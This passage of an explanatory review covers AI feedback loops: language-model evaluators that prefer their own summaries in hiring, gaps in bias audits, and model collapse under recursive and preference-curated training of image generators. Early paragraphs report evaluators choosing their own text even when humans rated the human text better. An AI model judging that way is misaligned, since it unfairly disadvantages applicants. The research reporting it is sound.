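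The researchers defined self-preference as

chance of choosing its own summary − chance of choosing the other summary

The larger models chose their own summaries over those written by a person by a margin of 67 to 82 percentage points, after adjustment for measurable features of the writing. A margin of 82 points means the model chooses its own summary 91 times out of 100. The models tended to do so even when human judges thought the person's summary was better.

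Xu and colleagues simulated hiring rounds in which a model shortlisted four of ten résumés. Five résumés had summaries written by humans, and the other five had the model's own summaries of the same candidates. The résumés with the model's summaries were 23 to 60 per cent more likely to be shortlisted, depending on the occupation. The researchers warn of "lock-in", in which applicants adopt the favoured style because it works, and that style then becomes standard. They simulated only one round at a time, so they did not test this prediction.

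Self-preference was much less consistent when both summaries came from AI. GPT-4o, for example, tended to choose summaries by a competitor, DeepSeek-V3, over its own. Two simple changes reduced GPT-4o's preference for its own summaries over human-written ones. Telling it to ignore whether a person or an AI had written the text lowered the figure from 82 to 61 points, and letting it vote alongside two small models with little self-preference lowered it to 30.

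Pagan, Ebling and colleagues (2026), in *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models*, examined a market in which every applicant uses AI. Eleven models wrote cover letters for 500 candidates, and nine of those models scored the applications from 1 to 10. When the evaluators saw only the letter, those by Gemini 3.5 Flash, the most favoured model, scored 0.45 points above each evaluator's average. Those by the least favoured, a small model that runs on a laptop, scored 0.53 below. When the evaluators also saw the CV, the largest advantage fell to 0.12 points, but in the worst combination of models, about 1.8 of 25 strong candidates still lost their place to weaker ones solely because of which models wrote the letters.

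Most of this preference came from measurable features of style, such as readability and how closely the letter matched the job advertisement. Pagan and colleagues found little sign that the evaluators responded to a hidden signature of the writing model. The loop could therefore arise whenever the writers and evaluators have learned the same idea of good writing, even if no model recognises its own work. Reward models from different teams similarly favour similar faces.

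The loop can also run through other parts of recruitment. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of recruitment systems, describes language models that fill gaps in résumés, rewrite job descriptions and train the smaller models that rank applicants. It warns that this introduces "circularity" and a risk that the models will invent facts about a person's career.

### Where faces differ from text

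Human readers may push in the opposite direction. Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, studied 7,462 applications to a US master's programme in public policy. In 2025, 56 per cent of applicants submitted at least one essay that was probably written mainly by AI, although the programme prohibited this. In the two preceding admission rounds, each such essay was associated with a chance of admission about 1.5 percentage points lower, after adjusting for many other characteristics. The essays were better written on average, so quality doesn't explain the penalty. In a separate test, admissions staff could often recognise AI writing, and they rated essays lower when they believed AI had written them.

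Participants in Alvero and colleagues' experiment did not penalise generated faces in this way, even though people can usually recognise them. The two settings are not directly comparable, because the university had banned AI-written essays and participants in the hiring experiment had no such rule to apply. Still, human disapproval seems less certain to limit the use of polished portraits than that of polished writing.

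Other differences make the loop weaker for faces. An applicant can replace every sentence of a letter in seconds, but a generated portrait has to resemble the person who comes to the interview. Many employers never ask for a photograph. Employers can also drop a type of evidence that has become too easy to fake. *Who hired this bot* (2025), from the Berlin research institute HIIG, reports that some companies no longer expect cover letters or now place more weight on meeting applicants in person. This weakens the loop for text but could strengthen it for looks, because interviewers can judge an applicant's real face when they meet.

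The self-preference experiments also have no direct equivalent for pictures. They compared descriptions of the same candidate by different writers, including the evaluating model. None of these studies ran a similar test with images, which would show a model one person's portrait as edited by several image generators, including one from the model's own developer. The research on text does establish that a selection loop can start without any change in human taste, as long as applicants and employers rely on models with similar preferences.

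### What the required audits measure

The best-known audit requirement is New York City's Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023. Employers that use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion must have an independent auditor test them for bias every year, and must publish a summary. The main measure is

impact ratio = selection rate of one group / selection rate of the most selected group

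Auditors calculate this by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. They don't have to calculate it by attractiveness.

A tool could therefore heavily favour good-looking people and still pass. Suppose it advances 60 per cent of attractive applicants and 40 per cent of the rest, and half the applicants in every group are attractive. Each group then has a selection rate of 50 per cent, and every impact ratio is 1. The audit would detect a problem only if the looks the tool favoured were more common in one sex or race. Racial differences in automated attractiveness scores make this a realistic possibility, but the audit would record it as racial bias without examining the role of looks. New York City has separately prohibited discrimination by height and weight since November 2023, but the annual audit does not cover those either.

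The EU's AI Act takes a broader approach. It classes systems for recruiting and selecting workers as high-risk, so developers must manage risks, examine their data for bias and allow for human oversight. In 2023, when the Act was still a draft, HTW Berlin, a university of applied sciences, pointed out that no explicit legal or practical standards existed for assessing the fairness of such tools. Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Simplifying European AI Regulation* discusses the changes to the Act that the European Commission proposed in its Digital Omnibus of November 2025. The resulting amendment took effect in July 2026 and postponed the duties for hiring systems to December 2027.

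Even then, the Act won't require a separate test for attractiveness. Its rules on data focus on harm to fundamental rights and on discrimination that EU law already prohibits. In employment, EU law prohibits discrimination by sex, racial or ethnic origin, religion or belief, disability, age and sexual orientation, but not by looks as such. A system that marked down applicants for wrinkles or a facial disfigurement might still unlawfully discriminate by age or disability. National law can go further, as in France, where employers may not discriminate by physical appearance.

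An appearance audit would not be technically difficult. Auditors could submit the same application twice, once with the original portrait and once with a filtered one, and compare the scores, as Gulati and colleagues did with faces alone. They would need several kinds of edit, because a single filter changes apparent age and skin texture along with attractiveness.

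## Recursive training without human selection

Generated portraits that people post online can end up in the training data for the next image generator. This recursive training can reduce variety even if nobody prefers one face to another, because sampling error builds up from one model to the next.

### How a rare feature disappears

Suppose 1 per cent of the people in a large collection of photographs have a feature such as a white streak in their hair. A developer trains a generator on 100 of these photographs. The next developer has only that generator's pictures and trains a new generator on 100 of them, and so on. To isolate the effect of sampling, suppose also that each generator exactly reproduces the proportions in its training images.

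A randomly chosen photograph lacks the feature with probability 0.99, so the chance that all 100 lack it is

0.99^100 ≈ 0.37

In about 37 per cent of cases, then, the first generator's training pictures don't include the feature, so it never generates the feature. Later generators don't either, because the feature is missing from their training pictures too, and only outside data can bring it back.

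If exactly one of the 100 photographs has the feature, the risk of losing it in the next round is again 37 per cent. If two happen to have it, the risk falls to about 13 per cent. Overall, the feature has disappeared from about 53 per cent of such chains after two rounds, 73 per cent after five and 84 per cent after ten.

The average share across many chains stays at 1 per cent, since luck raises it in some chains and lowers it in others. But once the share reaches zero in a chain, it stays there. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) show in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* that every chain of this kind eventually produces only one outcome, and that each outcome's chance of being the one that remains equals its original share. The white streak would vanish from 99 chains in 100, and in the remaining one everybody would have it. Sampling error alone therefore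 favours common features, whether or not they are attractive.

Larger samples reduce the risk of losing a feature, but very rare features can still disappear. With 10,000 images per round, a feature found in 1 per cent of people is almost certain to appear in the next sample, but one found in one person in 10,000 has a 37 per cent chance of being left out. A combination of traits can also be very rare even when each trait is fairly common. A collection may include many people with freckles and many elderly men, but few elderly Korean men with freckles.

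Real generators don't copy proportions exactly. Shumailov and colleagues add two further sources of error: a network may be unable to represent the true pattern, and training may fail to find the best fit. Either can speed up or slow down the loss of rare cases, and can also make a model produce things that were never in the data. Shumailov and colleagues call the loss of rare cases early collapse. In late collapse, the output bears little resemblance to the original data and often varies much less.

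The two stages can be many training rounds apart. Suppose nose width follows a bell curve, and each model estimates the average and variance from the previous model's output. Shumailov and colleagues prove that in such a case the variance eventually shrinks to zero. But with 100 samples per round, it typically falls by about 1 per cent each time and takes roughly 70 rounds to halve, whereas a rare feature can vanish in a single round.

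### The early experiments

Shumailov and colleagues tested recursive training on a small language model, with each generation learning from text the previous one wrote. They measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts real text better. Perplexity began at 34 and rose by 20 to 28 points when they kept none of the original text. It rose only slightly when they included a random 10 per cent of the original text in each round.

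In *Self-Consuming Generative Models Go MAD*, Alemohammad, Casco-Rodriguez and colleagues (2024) trained a series of image generators, including StyleGAN2 models that produced faces. (MAD stands for Model Autophagy Disorder, by analogy with mad cow disease.) They trained each new model from scratch and compared three mixes of training data. When models learned only from earlier models' output, the faces became less varied within five generations, and a faint cross-hatched pattern grew stronger with each generation. Including a fixed set of real photographs delayed the decline but did not stop it. With enough new photographs in each round, the models maintained quality and variety.

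They also varied a setting that keeps a generator close to its most typical outputs. Such settings are common because they make pictures look cleaner. In the experiments, staying closer to typical outputs preserved quality but made variety fall faster, without anyone having to pick out pictures. In a simplified model that uses a bell curve, a setting of 0.7 multiplies the variance by 0.7 in each round, leaving about 17 per cent of it after five rounds.

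In *Nepotistically Trained Generative Image Models Collapse*, Bohacek and Farid (2023) retrained Stable Diffusion 2.1 on its own pictures of people. They chose 900 photographs, 30 for each combination of two genders, five racial groups and three age bands, and had the generator redraw them. They retrained it on these images with captions such as "a photo of a young Hispanic woman", generated 900 new faces and repeated the process, for five rounds in all.

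The generated faces improved slightly after one round and were badly distorted by the fifth. The same happened when the researchers mixed in real photographs, even when only one image in 30 was generated. Training on real photographs alone did no damage, so the retraining procedure did not cause the distortion. Matching the colours of the generated faces to real ones didn't help, and neither did replacing faces that had obvious faults.

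Faces also became more alike, most clearly when more than 10 per cent of the training images were AI-generated. The damage also appeared in images from prompts unrelated to portraits, such as a football team grilling hamburgers at a ski resort. Bohacek and Farid then retrained a model that had been trained on 25 per cent generated images, using only real photographs for five more rounds. Some faces recovered, but others remained distorted.

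This is the most alarming result for anyone worried about generated faces on the web, but it comes from one generator and very small training sets. The researchers leave open what causes the damage and whether another company's pictures would do the same. Distorted faces are also easy to spot, so a developer would be unlikely to release a model that produces them. A slow loss of unusual but well-drawn faces would be much easier to miss.

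### Replacing old data or adding to it

Many early studies discarded the old data in each round. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, argue that this is unrealistic because developers' collections tend to grow as generated material accumulates alongside real data. They compared both approaches in language models, a model of molecules and a face generator. Replacing the data led to collapse in all three. When data accumulated, the language models got no worse over the rounds and the molecule model stayed about the same.

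They explain the difference with linear regression, the fitting of a straight-line relationship to noisy data. If each round replaces the data, it adds the same amount of error, so ten rounds give ten times the error of one. If data accumulate in equal batches, the newest batch makes up only 1/i of the pool in round i. Its noise therefore shifts the fit by about 1/i as much, and the squared error grows by 1/i²:

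1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + … < 1.65

The error stays below 1.65 times that of the first round, however many rounds follow. This limit depends on the real data as well as the size of the pool. When the researchers modelled equally large pools of purely synthetic data, each round added 1/i instead, and that sum grows slowly without limit.

The face experiment gives weaker support to the argument that accumulating data avoids collapse. Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained variational autoencoders, an older and simpler kind of image generator, on CelebA portraits. When synthetic images replaced the earlier data, the models ended up producing a single face. When synthetic images were added to the earlier data, the error still rose, though much more slowly, and the faces became less varied. They still differed in major ways such as gender, but glasses and accessories disappeared. This loss of variety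 matters for beauty norms, and the phrase "avoids collapse" understates it.

Part of the disagreement is about terminology. *Self-Improving Diffusion Models with Synthetic Data* (2024) distinguishes mitigating the decline, so that it levels off, from preventing it, so that later models are at least as good as the first. Accumulation can mitigate the decline without preventing it. The paper says no earlier method had fully prevented the decline in a closed loop without outside information, and it proposes one intended to do so.

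If one of the original 100 photographs shows the white streak, keeping an archive of them in the pool stops the feature from vanishing. After nine more batches of 100 generated images, at least one image in 1,000 still shows the streak, so it has become at most ten times rarer. If none of the original 100 shows it, keeping them doesn't help, and only new photographs would.

Generators also learn from other companies' output. In *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?*, Wu, Zhou and Su (2026) treat the models as a network. They prove, for a broad class of statistical models, that errors stay under control if every model has some path, directly or through other models, back to a reliable source such as real data. Earlier work they cite suggests that models that all learn from one another may perform better but also behave more alike.

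### Diffusion models with a fixed share of fresh data

Most of today's image generators are diffusion models or close relatives, which start from noise and remove it in steps. In November 2026, Khelifa, Turner and Venkataramanan, in *Quantifying Error Propagation and Model Collapse in Diffusion Models*, worked out how errors build up in them when a share α of each round's training data is fresh and the rest comes from the previous model. An error from m rounds ago still counts, but reduced by the factor

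(1 − α)^(2m)

They also trained models for 20 rounds on artificial data with several clusters. The middle columns below are calculated from the formula, assuming each round adds the same error. The theory gives these totals only up to constant factors.

| Fresh share | Error left after five rounds | Long-run total, relative to one round's error | Result after 20 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 35% | 5.3 | Clusters progressively dispersed |
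| 50% | 0.1% | 1.3 | Some spreading, clusters still visible |
| 90% | almost none | 1.01 | Stable |

By this formula, the mix that ruined Stable Diffusion, one generated image in 30, should have done almost no lasting harm. But the theory assumes that each round's error is small, which requires a great many training images. Retraining a large model on 900 pictures may well break that assumption. For a developer who trains on hundreds of millions of images, the theory is probably a better guide than the Stable Diffusion result, but nobody has run the experiment at that scale.

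In *Recursively Trained Diffusion Models* (2026), the same three researchers ask where the process ends up. They find a cause of drift that remains even if every model learns perfectly. Developers usually stop removing noise slightly before the end, because the calculations become unstable there, and the little that remains blurs the range of outputs. The next model learns from the blurred range and adds some blur of its own. After many rounds, the output settles into a fixed mixture:

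α × (data blurred once) + α(1 − α) × (data blurred twice) + α(1 − α)² × (data blurred three times) + …

If half the data is fresh, half of this mixture has gone through one round of blurring, a quarter through two and an eighth through three. If only 10 per cent is fresh, about 35 per cent of the mixture has gone through more than ten rounds.

"Blur" here means a loss of differences between pictures as well as a loss of sharpness in each one. Small separate clusters merge into their neighbours well before the overall average or spread changes much. If faces follow this pattern, a distinctive minority look would fade into the majority while summary statistics still looked normal. The researchers propose stopping a little closer to the end in each successive round. They prove that this eventually removes the compounding in the ideal case, though errors from imperfect learning would remain.

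### Forecasting the loss of a rare group

*Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration*, published by Zhang, Du and Luhan in November 2026, describes a way to estimate the risk to a particular group before training a long series of models. They train many models for a single round, on data sets containing different numbers of rare examples, and record how often each model then produces the rare kind. They then use probability theory to calculate the chance of drawing each number of rare examples in the following round, and combine the two results to forecast several rounds.

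They count a group as lost if its core, its most typical members, falls below half its original share by the sixth round. In one test, each model learned from 128 examples, 40 of them fresh, and the rare group made up 5 per cent of the real data. The researchers also added random noise to the generated examples. They forecast a 25.6 per cent chance of loss, and the rate in the full chains was 26.4 per cent. Across nine kinds of model, the average forecast error was between 2.6 and 5.7 percentage points. For a tenth, a standard version of the diffusion method DDIM, it was 16.4 points, because that model kept drifting in a way a single round didn't reveal.

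In Zhang and colleagues' test on small pictures of clothing, a classifier still labelled more than a fifth of the images as bags after six rounds, but the most typical bags had fallen to 57 per cent of their original share. Noise had caused the classifier to label other items as bags and had made the real bags less typical. Similarly, the share of faces that software labels "older woman" could hold steady while deeply lined faces disappeared. This is speculation, since the researchers tested only clothing and artificial data, but most audits of generated people count labels of this kind and could miss such a change.

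### When minority groups disappear

In *Fairness Feedback Loops*, Wyllie, Shumailov and Papernot (2024) studied how recursive training affects social groups. They trained chains of generators alongside chains of classifiers, with each classifier learning from generated images labeled by the previous one. One task was to predict whether a CelebA face was attractive, and they examined the effects by gender.

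Within a few generations, one gender, which the researchers call the minoritised group, fell to 0 per cent of the generated faces, and the classifiers' accuracy dropped by 15 per cent. The classifier put most of the remaining faces in the unfavourable class, presumably "not attractive", although the original data leaned towards the favourable class. The images had deteriorated badly by then, so the labels may not mean much, but the result is a reason not to assume that collapse always makes faces more attractive.

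The outcome also varied between collections. Faces from a chain based on FairFace, a collection balanced by race and gender, deteriorated just as badly but kept their balance between groups. Wyllie and colleagues conclude that it is hard to predict which group will take over. *Data Feedback Loops* partly explains this, finding that how far bias grows is closely linked to whether a model's outputs behave like samples from its training data. Bias grows little when a generator reproduces each group's share accurately, but a generator that slightly over-produces the majority enlarges it with each round of training.

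A developer who checks each model only against current data might not notice the decline. In some of the chains, new classifiers were nearly 100 per cent accurate and seemed perfectly fair when measured against the previous classifier's labels. The decline appeared only when they were compared with the original data.

Wyllie and colleagues tried to counter the loss by choosing training batches in which the groups were more evenly represented. This reduced unfairness in several experiments, including one with CelebA. It did not make the FairFace classifiers fairer, because the first generator already produced too few faces from most racial groups to balance the batches. Using real data for half of each training set slowed the collapse considerably.

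### What uniform faces can reveal about their cause

Rare features can disappear without any preference for beauty, so reward tuning isn't necessarily the reason a generator's faces look alike. Settings that keep a generator close to its typical output could also make its faces similar. Reward tuning can have this effect without any recursive training, as it did in Chen and colleagues' experiment with FLUX.1-dev.

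A rise in attractiveness wouldn't show that people had selected for beauty either. People tend to like average faces, so a generator that drifted towards the typical could produce better-looking people without any such selection. It's unclear whether it would, given how distorted the faces became in several of these experiments.

The features that go missing are a better clue to the cause. Sampling error removes rare features whether or not people like them, so a rare but admired eye colour should be as much at risk as an equally rare scar. Reward tuning should remove features that score badly, however common they are, and spare rare ones that score well. Several reward models give lower scores to chubby faces, which are not rare in ordinary photographs. Women over 40 are not rare in the population either, so recursive training is a poor explanation for their absence from the Toronto study's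 neutral images, unless they were already scarce in the generators' training images.

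## Recursive training when people choose the images and their taste adapts

People rarely post every picture a generator gives them. Midjourney, for example, has offered four pictures for a prompt and let the user enlarge a favourite, which is the one most likely to spread. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024) worked out what happens when each new generator trains on pictures that people chose like this. Sampling error alone removes rare looks whether or not anyone likes them, but selection in every round favours the looks people prefer.

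### An example with two types of face

Ferbach and colleagues extend the Bradley-Terry rule from two pictures to K. If r is the score that represents users' taste, then

chance of keeping picture 1 = e^r(1) / (e^r(1) + e^r(2) + … + e^r(K))

Suppose a generator makes two types of face, conventional and unconventional, in equal numbers. Users see two pictures at a time and keep one, and the next generator trains only on the kept pictures. In a mixed pair the conventional face wins 67 per cent of the time, about the rate in the contest that Mannering and colleagues constructed between attractive generated faces and less attractive photographs. If s is the share of conventional faces, then

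new s = s² + 2s(1 − s) × 0.67

The first term covers pairs of two conventional faces, which always leave a conventional one, and the second covers mixed pairs. The share of conventional faces rises from 50 per cent to 58.5, 66.8 and 74.3 per cent over the first three rounds. It passes 90 per cent in the sixth round and then approaches 100. Users' taste does not change, so the whole rise comes from applying one mild preference repeatedly.

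The example assumes that every generator exactly reproduces the shares in its training images, that all those images come from the previous generator, and that every user has the same taste. The speed of the change also depends heavily on the win rate, and most pairs of generated faces are probably more evenly matched than those in Mannering and colleagues' contest. With a win rate of 52 per cent, the conventional type would need about 26 rounds, instead of three, to reach 74 per cent. If users had the taste assumed in the example but chose from four pictures instead of two, the first round would raise the conventional type's share to 62.9 per cent.

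The conventional type's starting share affects only how quickly it takes over. If it begins at 10 per cent of the faces, it makes up half of them after seven rounds.

### Why the average score has to rise

Ferbach and colleagues prove that something similar happens with any number of looks. The proof is short when users choose between two pictures. Let u and v stand for e^r for each picture. A random pick would keep an average value of (u + v)/2. Under the Bradley-Terry rule, users keep the first picture with probability u/(u + v), so the average value they keep is (u² + v²)/(u + v). The difference is

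(u² + v²)/(u + v) − (u + v)/2 = (u − v)² / (2(u + v))

This is never negative, and it is zero only when the pictures score the same. Across random pairs, (u − v)² averages twice the variance of u. If u* is the highest value any of the generator's pictures can have, u + v is at most 2u*, and so

rise in the average of u ≥ variance of u / (2u*)

With K pictures, the factor of one half becomes (K − 1)/K. The average therefore rises fastest when the pictures differ most in score.

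The average can never exceed u*, so its increases must add up to a finite amount, which is possible only if the variance shrinks to zero. Ferbach and colleagues also show that the share of pictures near the top score never falls, so the generator cannot settle on a look that people like only moderately. In the long run, practically everything it makes has the top score.

The variance of the scores vanishes, but many different looks can remain. Pictures that tie for the top score keep their original proportions relative to one another. If users liked a thousand different faces equally, and more than any others, all thousand would survive. How far selection narrows the range of faces therefore depends on how many looks share the top score. Looks with nearly equal scores would take many rounds to separate.

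### Preference tuning without a reward model

When users choose from a very large number of pictures, each round multiplies the frequency of a picture by e^r and then rescales so that the total is 1. After t rounds,

frequency = original frequency × e^(t × r), rescaled

Preference tuning with a penalty for departing from the original model aims at nearly the same thing. Developers maximise the average reward minus β times the distance from the original model, where β sets the strength of the penalty. The ideal solution is

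frequency = original frequency × e^(r/β), rescaled

The two are equal when β = 1/t, so ten rounds of choosing and retraining have the same effect as tuning once with a penalty weight of 0.1.

A developer who skips preference tuning can therefore still get some of its effect by training on pictures that people chose to post. This requires neither a reward model nor the rejected pictures. The effect is weaker when people have few pictures to choose from, because choosing one of K pictures can make a look at most K times as common in each round.

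### What fresh images prevent

Now suppose that half of each round's training images are fresh and evenly balanced between the two types of face. The share of conventional faces then settles at about 58 per cent instead of approaching 100. The same calculation for other mixes gives:

| Fresh, balanced images in each round | Long-run share of conventional faces |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| 10% | 86% |
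| 50% | 58% |
| 90% | 51% |

Fresh images limit the shift without eliminating it. Ferbach and colleagues prove that, as long as scores vary at all, the generator's average of e^r stays above that of the reference data. They also limit how far it can drift. If η is the share of each round's images that are synthetic and it is below 1/K, no look can become more than

(1 − η) / (1 − Kη)

times as common as in the reference data. With four pictures to choose from and 10 per cent synthetic images, that limit is 1.5 times. At 25 per cent synthetic images or more, the result gives no limit.

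Mixing in fresh images also guarantees rare looks a minimum share. If half the training set is fresh and a look makes up 10 per cent of the fresh images, it can't fall below 5 per cent of the whole set, however much users dislike it. This only holds if the fresh images include the look. In the two-type example, if 80 per cent of the fresh images showed conventional faces, their share would settle at about 84 per cent.

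Ferbach and colleagues tested the theory on CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small photographs divided equally into ten classes, such as aeroplanes, cats and trucks. In each round, their generator made 50,000 pictures and a simulated chooser kept 2,500. When the chooser favoured pictures that a classifier rated as likely to show an aeroplane, the output collapsed to aeroplanes within ten rounds.

Another reward was the classifier's confidence in its prediction, whichever class it predicted. The classifier was more confident about some classes than others, and the class shares grew steadily more unequal. When two thirds of each round's images were real, the shares stayed roughly even, and the average reward rose and then levelled off.

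Something similar could happen with faces. Suppose people keep whichever portrait looks cleanest, and a generator draws conventional faces most cleanly because its training images contain more of them. Conventional faces would then spread even if nobody thought them more beautiful. The experiment makes this plausible, but it didn't use portraits or have people choose the images.

### When taste follows the pictures

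Users' taste stays fixed in all of this, but Wei and colleagues let it change. They describe each picture by a list of features, and users' taste by another list of the same length. The score r is high when the two lists point in the same direction. Before applying the choice rule, they multiply r by a number τ, the sharpness of choice. A picture that matches users' taste perfectly beats one that has nothing in common with that taste 73 per cent of the time at τ = 1 and 99.3 per cent of the time at τ = 5.

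Two updates then alternate:

new share of x = (1 − η) × share of x in reference data + η × current share of x × H(x)

new taste = (1 − β) × current taste + β × average features of the new output

H(x) is the factor by which users' choices raise or lower the share of x. In this model, β is the speed at which taste drifts towards what the generator currently shows, and is unrelated to the tuning penalty.

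With no reference data, any single look can be a resting point, where the generator makes only that look and users want only that look. Which one the system reaches depends on where it starts. If the only difference between two types of face is that one starts out slightly more common and slightly better liked, users choose that type more often, the next generator makes more of it, and taste moves further towards it until it takes over. The other type would have taken over if it had started ahead. When taste is fixed, the preferred type takes over whatever its starting share.

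How fast taste drifts can also determine which type of face takes over. In an invented case, 20 per cent of faces are type A, users initially want only type A, and they choose from very many pictures with τ = 1. If taste moves 1 per cent of the way in each round, type A takes over before taste has changed much. If taste moves all the way at once, users come to prefer the more common type B, and type A disappears.

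The formal lock-in theorem applies only when one look starts out dominant and users' taste is already close to it. If the looks have no features in common, the leading one must make up more than 87.5 per cent of the output. The theorem also fails if another look has exactly the same features as the dominant one, because users then have no basis for choosing between them and both can persist.

With enough reference data, Wei and colleagues prove that there is one stable outcome, which the system reaches from any starting point. The condition is

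η × (L₁ + 2 × L₂) < 1, where L₁ = 2e^(2τ) × (2 + e^(2τ)) and L₂ = 2τ × e^(4τ)

L₁ and L₂ are upper limits on how strongly a small change in the output or in taste can affect the next round. At τ = 1 they are about 139 and 109, so the guarantee holds only if less than 0.3 per cent of the training images are synthetic. Even as τ approaches zero and users pick almost at random, the synthetic share must be below 17 per cent to meet the condition, although random picking is harmless in this model at any mix that includes some reference data. The condition is sufficient for stability but far from necessary, so it does not show how much synthetic data a developer can safely use.

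### What the experiments with drifting taste show

Wei and colleagues also ran their main experiments on CIFAR-10, with τ = 5 and a simulated user who at first wanted only aeroplanes. In each round, the generator made 10,000 pictures, the user selected 5,000, and the researchers trained the generator on a mix of these and real photographs. The real photographs were split evenly among the ten classes.

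| Synthetic share of each round | Result after up to 20 rounds |
|---|---|
| 100% | Aeroplanes rose from about 10% to over 95% |
| 80% | Slightly less concentration |
| 50% | Aeroplanes levelled off at around 50% |
| 20% | Every other class stayed above 8% |
| 10% | All classes stayed close to equal |

When the user initially preferred cats, cats came to dominate the outputs of the fully synthetic run. With 90 per cent real photographs, both starting tastes led to similar, nearly even outputs. That training mix was stable even though the theorem, at τ = 5, applies only when fewer than one image in ten billion is synthetic.

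A different kind of image generator concentrated on aeroplanes more slowly. They made up 58 to 59 per cent of its pictures by the tenth round in three runs, and the pictures became blurry. In a version with news articles, more than 90 per cent of the language model GPT-2's output was sports stories within ten rounds.

These runs are better evidence about selection than about drifting taste, because taste moved only 1 per cent of the way towards the output in each round. After 20 rounds, about 82 per cent of the original taste remained. Wei and colleagues attribute the differences between the mixes to the synthetic share, not to changes in taste. When they made taste move 30 per cent of the way in each round, lock-in took longer. Taste quickly moved towards the still varied output, which weakened the preference for aeroplanes until aeroplanes became common enough to strengthen it again. Drift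 can therefore slow the narrowing at first if the output starts out more varied than people's taste.

The simulated choices were also much more decisive than those in the face contest. A 67 per cent win rate corresponds to a τ of about 0.7 when the two faces have nothing in common and users want only one of them. At τ = 1, the closest setting Wei and colleagues tried, the classes stayed nearly balanced for all 20 rounds.

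By the paper's equations, that run should have produced more than 90 per cent aeroplanes within about five rounds, and the main run at τ = 5 should have come close to 95 per cent in one round. The user's choices evidently changed the model far less in real training than the theory assumes. One reason may be that the user had to keep half of all the pictures. If no picture could be chosen twice, 1,000 aeroplanes could fill at most a fifth of the 5,000 places in the first round. Imperfect learning is another likely reason. A similar loop through a commercial generator might also be slower than the equations suggest, particularly if each round is a new model release.

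The studies that Wei and colleagues cite in support of drift concern writing. In one, a biased writing assistant shifted users' opinions on the topic they were writing about. Experiments on faces and bodies also find that exposure can shift preferences, but mostly within a single session. Faces also vary continuously, unlike distinct classes such as aeroplanes and frogs, so a generator could move gradually towards one look without any class disappearing.

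The model also treats all users as having the same taste. Wei and colleagues sketch versions with several groups, or with a taste that responds less than proportionally to a large difference, but leave open whether those versions are stable.

### If viewers tire of a look

In *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations*, Dean and Morgenstern (2022) note that users who receive very similar recommendations can quickly become bored. Boredom creates negative feedback because people want something less as it becomes more common.

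Suppose that in the example with two types of face, the conventional type's win rate falls by five percentage points for every ten that its share rises above 50 per cent. At a share of 84 per cent, it wins only half of the mixed pairs and stops spreading. The unconventional type then survives without fresh data. If boredom set in only after a delay, the conventional type's share could overshoot 84 per cent and then swing back, as fashions do.

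Research supports both drift and boredom. *Aesthetic Processing Differences Between Representational and Defamiliarized Photographic Images* describes one group of studies in which ratings fall as people see the same picture again, and another in which repetition makes people like it more. The methods may explain the difference, since people in the first group judge pictures continuously, while those in the second look first and judge later. Someone who votes on hundreds of generated pictures in a row is more like a participant in the first group, and someone who sees such faces in a feed for weeks before voting is more like one in the second. Drift and boredom can also combine. *Visual exploration in adults* reviews theories of this kind, which predict that people prefer things that are only partly familiar.

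The evidence leans towards a preference for familiar faces. *How Stable Are Human Aesthetic Preferences Across the Lifespan?* cites Park and colleagues, who found that after exposure, young adults preferred familiar faces but new natural scenes. The shift had disappeared a week later. Men and women may also differ. *The Great Porn Experiment V2.0* cites a study in which men were more drawn to new faces than women were on a second viewing.

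A shift in taste that fades within a week can influence later votes only if people keep seeing the kind of faces that caused it. Wei and colleagues' equation has no term that returns taste to an earlier state, so it probably overstates how long the effect of any one period of exposure lasts. Boredom doesn't guarantee variety either, because people who tire of one smooth, symmetrical face may choose another like it.

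### Choosing by conflicting tastes

Selection can preserve more than one look if users disagree. In *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse* (2026), Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues let two scores take turns. Each choice follows the first score with probability q and the second with probability 1 − q. When users choose from very many pictures,

new share of x = current share of x × (q × e^r₁(x)/Z₁ + (1 − q) × e^r₂(x)/Z₂)

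Here Z₁ and Z₂ are the current averages of e^r₁ and e^r₂. As a look becomes rare, the people who like it give the pictures a lower average score, so each remaining picture of that look gets a larger boost. Under certain conditions, both favourites survive. If each group cares little for the other's favourite, the favourites' shares approach q and 1 − q.

Falahati and colleagues show that this outcome is a weighted Nash bargain, a standard definition of a fair compromise. Each group's gain is how much better off it is than if it got only the other group's favourite. If the first group's favourite has share α, the gains are proportional to α and 1 − α, and the weighted product α^q × (1 − α)^(1 − q) is largest when α = q. The compromise is fair in the sense that each group's influence is proportional to how often its taste decides, so people who post more pictures have more influence.

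The protection is much weaker when users see few pictures or have only mild preferences. Applying the exact version of the update to the two types of face gives the share of choices that fans of a rare look must make for it to survive:

| Pictures to choose from | Each group's favourite wins 67% of mixed pairs | Each group always picks its favourite |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | over 50% | over 50% |
| 4 | over 41% | over 25% |
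| Very many | over 33% | almost any share |

With only two pictures to choose from, alternating between tastes amounts to a majority vote, and the minority's favourite disappears. Falahati and colleagues' proofs concern very large sets of pictures. In one of their simulations, the results practically matched the theory at around 256 pictures, far more than any user compares at once.

They also tested the idea on CIFAR-10 for 25 rounds, measuring variety as the equivalent number of equally common classes. This number was about one with a single preferred class, three with two preferences that each decided half the choices, and more than five with five preferences. But when two preferences decided 30 and 70 per cent of the choices, the output collapsed to almost a single class, although the theory predicts a 30:70 mixture when the preferences are far enough apart. The balance between preferences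 therefore seems to matter more in practice than in the proof.

Another test used PickScore, ImageReward and the LAION aesthetic predictor as the competing preferences. Output degraded most with a single reward model, less with two, and least with all three. But when PickScore was combined with ImageReward, variety in the aesthetic score fell about as low as with a single model. Mixing reward models preserves variety only in features that the models score differently. Several reward models favour attractive and oval faces, so alternating between them would probably do little to preserve other kinds of face.

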